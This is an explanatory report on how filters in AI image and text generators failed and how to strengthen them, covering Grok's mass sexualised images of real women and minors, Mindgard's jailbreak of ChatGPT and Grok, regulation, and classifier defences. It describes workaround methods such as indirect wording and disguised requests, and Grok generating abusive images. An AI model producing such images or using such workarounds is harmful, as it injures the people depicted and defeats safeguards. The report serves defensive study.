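At the end of 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began asking it to undress strangers in photographs, and Grok posted the resulting pictures. The users didn't need the secret codes or cryptographic puzzles that the proofs about filters rely on. xAI and X tightened the restrictions in January 2026. In June, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT's image generator after a security firm got it to produce violent and sexual scenes. Outsiders soon found gaps in both sets of changes.

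A user can get a harmful picture because the rules allow it, because the filter misses it, or because the restriction doesn't apply to the app they chose. A better classifier helps only when the filter misses the picture.

### Millions of pictures in nine days

Grok has its own account on X, and anyone could tag it in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for an altered version, which then appeared publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, reports that xAI introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's separate website in August 2025 and that requests to undress people on X increased throughout December. X also added a button for editing any picture on the site. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, which relays a report by the news agency AFP,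 dates the button to just before Christmas, while The Independent gives 29 December.

On 28 December, the Grok account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16, but such images continued to appear. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

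Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

| Count by | Images examined | Dates | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed* | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |

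Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, collected the pictures without filtering for content, had a Google model describe each one, and checked 100 by hand. About 8,500 users had requested them. About 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Only 6% of all the images showed recognisable public figures, which suggests that most of the other people pictured were ordinary users or minor influencers. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter asked for an image. More than 95% of the posts were replies, nearly always to someone else's post.

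Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Applying their 41% figure to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, found 12,995 sexualised images in its random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which scales this count up to an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images out of about 4.6 million.

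The totals of 1.8 million and 3 million conflict less than they seem to, because the larger one includes men and children and covers two more days. The Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent. All three counts include some pictures that hurt nobody. For example, an adult who asked to see himself in swimming trunks would add to the Center's total. None of the counts measured consent, which nobody can determine from a picture.

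The estimates for children are much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes 23,000 as a minimum, but it is the middle of that range. About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and he identified 30 of these by hand as girls or young women in minimal clothing. If such images were equally common among all 4.6 million, there would be about 7,000 of them. He covered an earlier week and used a different definition, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

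Smaller counts show a similar scale. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues.

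### First a paywall, then a block

In his first public response, on 3 January, Musk held users responsible, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what the chatbot produces.

On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but the change did not restrict what subscribers could request. Verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change, according to AI Forensics, and made virtually all of them afterwards. If verified accounts are the paying ones, and they had kept making images at the same rate while everyone else stopped, Grok would still have produced about 970,000 images in nine days, three times the number before the surge.

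A paywall can be a reasonable emergency measure because it takes effect immediately and some people will hesitate to request an illegal picture from an account linked to their payment details. But willingness to pay has little to do with whether someone intends to hurt anyone. X's paywall blocked free users with harmless requests, such as a cartoon of their dog, while subscribers who wanted to humiliate a colleague kept access. AI Forensics complained that X had monetised the restriction instead of removing the capability.

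The paywall also had a gap that had been reported before it was introduced. On 7 January, Wired and AI Forensics had reported that people were using Grok's own website to make fully explicit pornography, far more graphic than anything the chatbot posted on X. AI Forensics reviewed 2,000 conversations from the site and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported images of suspected minors to the French authorities.

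On 14 January, X announced a wider restriction, which AI Forensics dates to the 15th, that would stop all users, including paying ones, from getting the Grok account to produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". By 13 and 14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen from about half to below 10%. Since the drop came before or just as X made its announcement, xAI had probably begun to change the filter quietly. The paywall had also changed the mix of users, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the filter caused. AI Forensics concluded only that X had put some safeguards in place.

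The new rule was easier to enforce than a ban on images without consent, because a classifier can learn to recognise a bikini but can't tell whether the woman wearing it agreed to the picture. X therefore forbade a whole class of images, accepting that this included some that people might have wanted of themselves on a beach. But a rule about clothing has to cover many different garments, and Conger and colleagues found a week later that although Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

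The block also covered only Grok's account on X. On 20 January, AI Forensics wrote that people could still sexualise images of others with Grok, and two days later Conger and colleagues reported that its app and website still generated sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the separate app was still undressing real people in images.

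Much of the Grok episode therefore resulted from gaps in X's rules. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and "non-consensual nudity", but a woman in a digitally added bikini isn't nude, and until mid-January X had announced no restriction that clearly covered such images. AI Forensics stresses that users did not have to circumvent anything, so most of them were not using a workaround.

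X's rules did forbid the sexual exploitation of children, so either the filter missed the requests and images involving children or nothing was checking for them. Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda, sometimes in response to requests that named them outright. He took this as a sign that requests were not filtered enough. Even a simple list of banned words would have caught some of these requests, so the difficulty of classification is unlikely to explain why they got through.

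The third weakness was that someone stopped on X could continue using the same company's model on the website or app, which no improvement to the filter on X could have prevented. Pictures made there stayed private until somebody shared them, whereas the account on X had published every picture automatically, often directly under the victim's own post.

### Did the block on Grok last?

Later evidence is more encouraging than that from the first weeks, though none of it includes a failure rate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a follow-up by Wired. Researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably less common on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were also complaining about the tighter moderation, which is useful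 evidence because people who want to make deepfakes have no reason to pretend that a filter works.

Wired found that Grok's service was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, as well as explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. Users often got past the filter by describing what they wanted indirectly. The videos of invented women may not have broken xAI's rules, which permit a good deal of adult content, but the celebrity deepfakes are harder to excuse under a policy that bans "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity".

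In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a simple request could make Grok produce pictures of nude women and bloody body parts without explicitly asking for sexual or violent content. Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, had discovered the technique. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that someone could adapt it to make deepfakes of real people, although the article included no examples of this.

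When Axios tried the request, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and shared a video of the request still working the previous weekend. Both accounts may be true, because a model samples each answer afresh and Axios didn't say how many times it tried. SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then known, could also have changed something between the weekend and the test, but it did not respond to questions.

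Axios's failure to reproduce the result still suggests that the tighter filters had some effect. In January, people got abusive pictures on the first attempt by asking in ordinary words. A request that fails several times in a row will put off a casual user, even if it doesn't stop a patient one.

The company's handling of the report was less encouraging. Mindgard found the weakness on 11 June, reported it the next day and received an automated reply, according to its post *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July.

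### ChatGPT's image generator in June 2026

Mindgard had first used the request on ChatGPT. In early May it examined a prompt that was already circulating because it produced eerie pictures, and found that changing a word or two led to much worse ones, including scenes of sexual violence and severe injury. The BBC reported the finding in June. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, quotes Garraghan calling the prompt a completely innocent instruction with very bad results.

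Mindgard's later account makes the request sound less neutral. The request named no violent or sexual subject, so the model did supply that content, but an ordinary user asking for a birthday card would be unlikely to stumble on the altered version. The episode is better evidence of what the model can produce when someone tests its limits than of what it shows people by accident.

Reports do not make clear which model drew the pictures. InternetUA names GPT-5.4, which it describes as the second most recent public version of ChatGPT, but that is the language model behind the conversation, and a separate image model makes the pictures. The most likely candidate is ChatGPT Images 2.0, a new image model whose safety document OpenAI published on 21 April, about two weeks before Mindgard's test. Neither company has confirmed this, and Mindgard's post does not name a version.

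OpenAI told the BBC that it had looked into the trend and added safeguards against this type of request. It said it already used a combination of automated checks and human review. Mindgard tested again and reported that a minor variation still worked. The firm inferred that OpenAI had put a fairly simple classifier in front of the model without changing how the model itself behaved. That is plausible, and in 2023 OpenAI's fixes similarly stopped known workaround prompts much better than slightly altered ones. But an outsider can't tell a simple classifier from a sophisticated one with a lenient threshold, because either would let some reworded prompts through.

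Mindgard sells security testing, and its post ends by offering a checklist for managing AI risk. Alarming failures in famous products bring it customers, so it has a reason to show only the worst images. It also published no count of attempts or failures, so nobody outside the two companies knows how often the request worked. OpenAI's decision to add safeguards is still good evidence that the weakness was real.

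### Why a vague request is hard to filter

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures that help explain how such a request could succeed. They come from a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI ran the generator, used an automated grader to pick out the pictures that broke the rules, and checked how many of these its safeguards would have caught. One safeguard screened the request and another screened the image. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing.

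| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on requests | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In both modes, slightly under 1% of all the test images were forbidden and would have reached the user. Thinking mode produces fewer forbidden images, because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless image, but the safeguards miss a larger share of them.

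The checks are weaker against a request that looks harmless. In standard mode, the check on requests missed 156 of the 685 forbidden images, and the check on images then missed 27 of those 156, or about 17%. In thinking mode, the check on images missed 58 of the 242 forbidden images that had passed the first check, or 24%. Mindgard's request named nothing forbidden, so it may well have passed the first check too. The numbers are small and come from deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI had no reason to include Mindgard's prompt among them in April.

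The fault was in OpenAI's filters rather than its rules. The filters missed pictures that the company clearly meant to block, both before the repair and, if Mindgard is right, after it. InternetUA notes that the rules already banned sexual violence and did not allow erotic or extremely violent images outside certain educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. OpenAI had also postponed a planned "adult mode" in the spring, so it had not relaxed its restrictions on erotica.

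OpenAI's fix could not block images made by other companies' models. Mindgard says that the same request and its variations worked on a range of these models, including Grok. ChatGPT's images looked like real photographs of crimes, while Grok's were closer to horror films and glossy magazines. Garraghan suggested that the styles differed because the companies had trained their models on different material.

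It is unclear how well the June safeguards have held up. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5, and says its safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions. OpenAI's list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, already includes Images 2.6.

### Blocks, investigations and a ban

Governments reacted to Grok within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 12 January. A national block works immediately and doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. However, it also stops residents from using the tool for harmless tasks such as translation, and it protects them only from misuse by people inside the country. Someone abroad could still alter a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and post the result where her friends would see it.

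Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. AI Forensics published its account of both investigations only about a week after they began. In July, Axios described a continuing private lawsuit in the United States over claims that Grok created sexual deepfakes of children.

The European Commission began with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large online platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. In its published risk assessment, X called generative AI a significant source of risk, but AI Forensics found that it never named Grok. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It then investigated, and Vergnolle,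 writing on 3 December, still treats the case as undecided. She calls it a critical test of the law and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

Enforcement alone would not close the gaps in the Digital Services Act. According to AI Forensics, the law did not cover Grok's separate website and app in January, so a decision against X might not have affected the source of the most explicit images. The law also assumes that users supply the content and the platform removes it after a complaint. But Grok made the images itself, and a company that generates images can check them before anyone sees them. AI Forensics argued that xAI could hardly claim to be surprised, since people got the images with straightforward requests and the same group owned both the chatbot and the platform.

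xAI had made one relevant promise under other EU rules. It had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, and so committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The code isn't legally binding, although AI Forensics thought the EU's AI Office could open an investigation on the basis of it.

The EU's governments and Parliament, which were already revising the AI Act, then added a ban on "nudification" systems that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may no longer sell these systems in the EU or put them into service there, and nobody may use them, according to Antena 3. The ban applies to the AI system wherever people reach it, including through apps that contain it, so a company can't avoid the ban by moving the feature from a social network to a separate app.

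The Commission started with the companies through which people find these tools. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* reports that it sent formal requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they do to keep banned apps from spreading. The requests don't imply that any of these companies broke the law, but the answers could lead to investigations and fines. App stores are a sensible place to start because most people won't install software from anywhere else, though the stores have no control over someone who runs an open model at home.

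Depending on its exact scope, the ban might not have covered many of the pictures on X. Mejor Informado describes it as covering explicit sexual content that shows identifiable people without their permission. A bikini added to a stranger's photograph might not count as explicit, and such pictures made up a large part of those posted in January. AI Forensics had warned against this kind of definition, citing the example of a picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which can humiliate her without being sexual.

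It also matters whether the ban covers only systems designed to undress people or any system capable of it, and Mejor Informado describes it both ways. An app that advertises undressing would be banned under either description. If the ban covers any capable system, a general chatbot with a strict rule against undressing and a good filter could still be illegal, because some requests will always get through.

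## Which safeguards do better than a fixed filter, and at what cost?

Developers can do considerably better than a static filter, although none of their published methods stops every workaround. Anthropic has tested one alternative especially thoroughly, a classifier that learns from examples another model writes according to a list of rules. Its results since January 2025 show in unusual detail how many more requests are blocked and how much more computing power is used as a result of the extra protection.

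### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers because each starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that fall under each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
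2. Other software translates and rewords these examples and puts some of them into the style of known workarounds.
3. The developer trains two classifiers on the results, along with a collection of harmless requests. One classifier checks the user's request. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

When the rules change, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without waiting for users to send enough forbidden requests to learn from. Like any other classifier, it stays the same until the company retrains it.

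Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal workaround, a single approach that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on serious attempts over two months. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a real product.

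The test also revealed a mistake in the software outside the classifiers. One participant seemed to have found a universal workaround, but the software was still sending users up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole product, not only the filter.

To make a more practical version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, wrote a longer list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. Machine-generated workarounds about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance, but the same rate on a service with a billion requests a day would mean 3.8 million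 extra refusals daily. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists would face more extra refusals than the average suggests.

People defeated a model guarded by classifiers within a week. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal workaround. Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. The challenge was easier than real misuse in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a poisoner could learn only by trying the method.

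### Judging an answer together with the request

The 2025 design had a gap because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. If the request tells the model to use innocent words for forbidden things, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with a classifier that rereads the conversation as the answer grows. They then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needs.

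Paid testers tried to defeat four systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one approach got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table gives the cost of each system's filters relative to the oldest design:

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic blocked | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
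| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The small classifier in the third system checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, which decides whether to block it. The larger classifier costs about three times as much per request. If the small one passes on 10% of traffic, the system costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what it would cost to send everything to the larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because each one only leads to a second check. But a forbidden request that it misses never reaches the larger classifier.

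The newest system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. If h is the list of these numbers for one token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of learned weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers, and b is a learned constant. The researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. If the oldest design added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 version did,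 the newest adds less than 1%.

The drop in cost is much better established than the drop in failures. If the newest system had been no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. Nobody in the paid tests found a way to get all eight questions answered on either of the last two systems, but experts outside the reward programme did find universal workarounds for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

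Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system blocked 0.05% of traffic, and they compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Their own version of the older design blocked only 0.073%, so the fairer comparison gives a reduction of about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025 and includes any forbidden requests that the system correctly caught. Since forbidden requests are rare, many of the blocked requests could have been harmless.

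A workaround can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, which it normally answered correctly 74.2% of the time. When they disguised the questions and answers in two of the ways that had defeated the older filters, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Someone who gets past a filter this way may receive instructions that don't work. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other disguises could do less damage.

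Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later passed peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but the paper's main text doesn't report their results separately.

### When several filters miss the same requests

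If a company combines three filters that each miss 10% of forbidden requests, and their errors are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of them. A service that received 100,000 forbidden requests a day would let 100 through.

But filters with similar training often fail on the same requests. Suppose that 5% of forbidden requests are in a language that none of the three filters understands. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining requests. If those errors are independent, the combined miss rate is

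0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, fifty times as high. For other sizes of shared blind spot:

| Requests that all three filters are bound to miss | Combined miss rate | Missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1,070 |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5,010 |
| 10% | 10% | 10,000 |

A fourth filter with the same blind spot would hardly help. A mediocre filter that understood the missing language could help a great deal.

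In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in standard mode, one check missed 22.8% of the forbidden images and another missed 12.7%. If their errors had been independent, both checks would have missed 2.9% of the images. Both actually missed 3.9%, so the extra overlap was fairly small, probably because one check examined words and the other examined pictures.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for the same kind of difference among text filters by comparing their scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Claude. They found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more workarounds than averaging two classifiers' scores, although the probe took almost no computation to run.

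Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the testers' prompts to measure what each layer of the 2025 prototype added. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training, and trained refusals lowered this only to 14%. The filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and the filter on answers to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because many testers had changed the questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail.

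Layering filters can also increase false positives. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of permitted requests, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 3%. A company can avoid this by blocking a request only when both of two filters flag it, but then a forbidden request gets through if either filter misses it.

### Reading the rules at the time of use

A company can also give a classifier its rules when it checks a text. OpenAI released two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the developer supplies a written policy along with the message, answer or conversation, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it. The developer can read this reasoning. A firm with a homework helper could add a line that allows descriptions of killings in history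 lessons but not in bedtime stories, and the new rule would apply to the next request. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, changes that used to take weeks can take hours.

OpenAI reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It is high only if both are high. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the models on two public sets of labelled text:

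| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 79.8% | 81.0% |

If precision and recall were both 82.9%, about one in six flagged texts would break no rule, and the classifier would miss about one in six forbidden texts. On a live service, where forbidden requests are much rarer than in a typical test set, a far larger share of the flags would be wrong. A company can't work out from these results how many harmless requests it would block, because an F1 score combines the two kinds of error. The results also come from fixed test sets, so they don't measure how well the models would resist users who keep changing their requests.

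This flexibility takes time and computing power, because the model has to reason about each text. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, where developers lack examples, or where a good explanation matters more than speed. Maginative reports that OpenAI spent up to 16% of total computing on this sort of safety reasoning in recent launches. Anthropic's newest filter adds much less computing, but it covers only a few weapons subjects.

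OpenAI produced all these scores itself, but outsiders can check them more easily than Anthropic's because they can download both the models and the test sets. A company choosing a filter would learn more from a trial on its own policy and users' requests than from either set of scores.

### Updating a filter from a few failures

Classifiers that read a company's policy adapt quickly when the company changes its rules, but users may also find new ways around rules that haven't changed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer could learn from a single successful workaround. The researchers chose six families of workaround and took one successful example from each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per family, which the researchers used to retrain a filter that screens users' requests.

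In tests with three language models, retraining the filter cut the success rate of new attempts from the same families by an average of 99.6%, and of attempts that modified the approach by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attempts of each kind that would have succeeded before, about 4 ordinary ones and 64 modified ones would still succeed. Generating more imitations helped much more than using a better model to write them.

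Peng and colleagues set the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and the retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests from a collection of real conversations. Retraining takes computing power, but the filter doesn't get bigger, so checking each request takes about as much computing power as before. In a quicker method, a model wrote search patterns to match the known workarounds. This did well on close copies but much worse on modified versions.

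The experiment assumed that the company would discover each successful workaround soon after it happened, although users have little reason to report one. The self-trained filter in *JailbreaksOverTime* didn't need such reports, but it kept up only with gradual changes. Rapid updates also help more against some harms than others. They could interrupt someone who needs weeks of help with a complicated project, but they come too late if someone wanted a single humiliating picture of a classmate and already has it.

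Anthropic had to make an urgent update in June 2026 after the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model failed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched the model on 9 June with its strongest safeguards so far. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

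Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic argues that the failure was minor because several weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It had also set the original filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past it would reach only these. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique reached only requests of this kind.

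The new classifier wrongly flags more routine programming requests, though Anthropic didn't publish a rate. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is less disruptive than a refusal, but users still noticed. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind reran its tests and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, which the group blamed on requests going to the older model. Nobody has independently verified that result. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, not a published failure rate.

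### Watching the account

A classifier that reads a whole conversation can still miss a pattern spread over several conversations, such as an essay requested in parts, but monitoring the account can reveal it. Monitoring can also catch people before they find a workaround, because they usually fail many times first. In Anthropic's paid tests of its newest system, the one serious failure came after 30 hours of work.

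Counting an account's flags identifies persistent offenders far more reliably than a single flag can. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of permitted requests, and a company reviews any account with at least five flags in a month. Someone who sends 1,000 permitted requests a month has a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only about a one in 6,000 chance of five or more. Someone who makes 100 forbidden requests, of which the filter catches 95%, will almost certainly get at least five flags.

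This works less well for people whose harmless requests resemble forbidden ones. If the same filter wrongly flags 1% of a chemist's requests, the chemist has a 97% chance of reaching five flags in a month. Staff would then have to read the chemist's conversations to learn that nothing was wrong, which raises the same privacy problem that angered AI Dungeon's players. An abusive user can also spread the attempts across several accounts.

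Anthropic said that, outside the public challenge, it could monitor users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and it now looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. OpenAI warns and suspends organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels. Neither company appears to have published a test of how many workarounds such monitoring stops, how many innocent accounts it affects or what it costs, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

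### Limiting who can use a capability

Some companies withhold their models' most dangerous abilities from the general public. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to vetted users.

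Vetting users makes filtering easier because it changes who sends the requests. A bank and a thief can both benefit from finding a weakness in the bank's software, and a classifier may not be able to distinguish them from the request alone. If the AI provider has already confirmed that the user works for the bank, it can answer with less risk and block fewer legitimate requests.

Vetting harms legitimate users who don't get in. A large bank can probably prove its identity, but a volunteer who maintains free software may find that harder and still have thousands of users to protect. Identity checks can also fail because of a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and companies may lack the checks they need. When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic cut off its American customers too because it couldn't tell them apart from everyone else.

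No company seems to have published failure rates from before and after it restricted access. The effect would be hard to measure because a company rarely learns what the people it turned away would have done. The number of people with access is at least easy to verify. Workarounds found by members of the public are also of little use on a model the public can't reach.

### How much effort does a workaround take?

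The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards from several companies by measuring how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on evaluations since November 2023. According to the UK government's accompanying announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal workaround rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The experts still found a way past every system they tested.

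Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to defeat safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. Safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to defeat, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies seem to have put most of their effort into subjects where a failure could kill many people, which is sensible, but a person targeted by harassment gets much less protection.

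More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. Davies reports an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Companies therefore can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable.

These are the most useful independent figures available because the institute tested several companies' products and doesn't sell a competing one. They measure how long specialists took to find a workaround. Seven hours is enough to put off most curious users, but if the person who succeeds posts the result, everyone else may be able to copy it in a few minutes until the company responds.

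In an older experiment, *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effort of ordinary users. It changed an image model's parameters instead of adding a filter. The software has the model generate the unwanted images, trains a copy to produce more of them, and works out how the copy's parameters changed. It then adjusts the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. The edited model still accepts requests for the unwanted images but tends to draw something else.

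The researchers recruited 32 people, mostly in their early twenties, and asked each to draw two subjects with both the original and the edited model. They used harmless stand-ins for forbidden subjects, such as a cat in place of a snake, and allowed 15 attempts per task. Everyone succeeded quickly with the original model. With the edited one, 65% failed, and the others needed an average of 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original.

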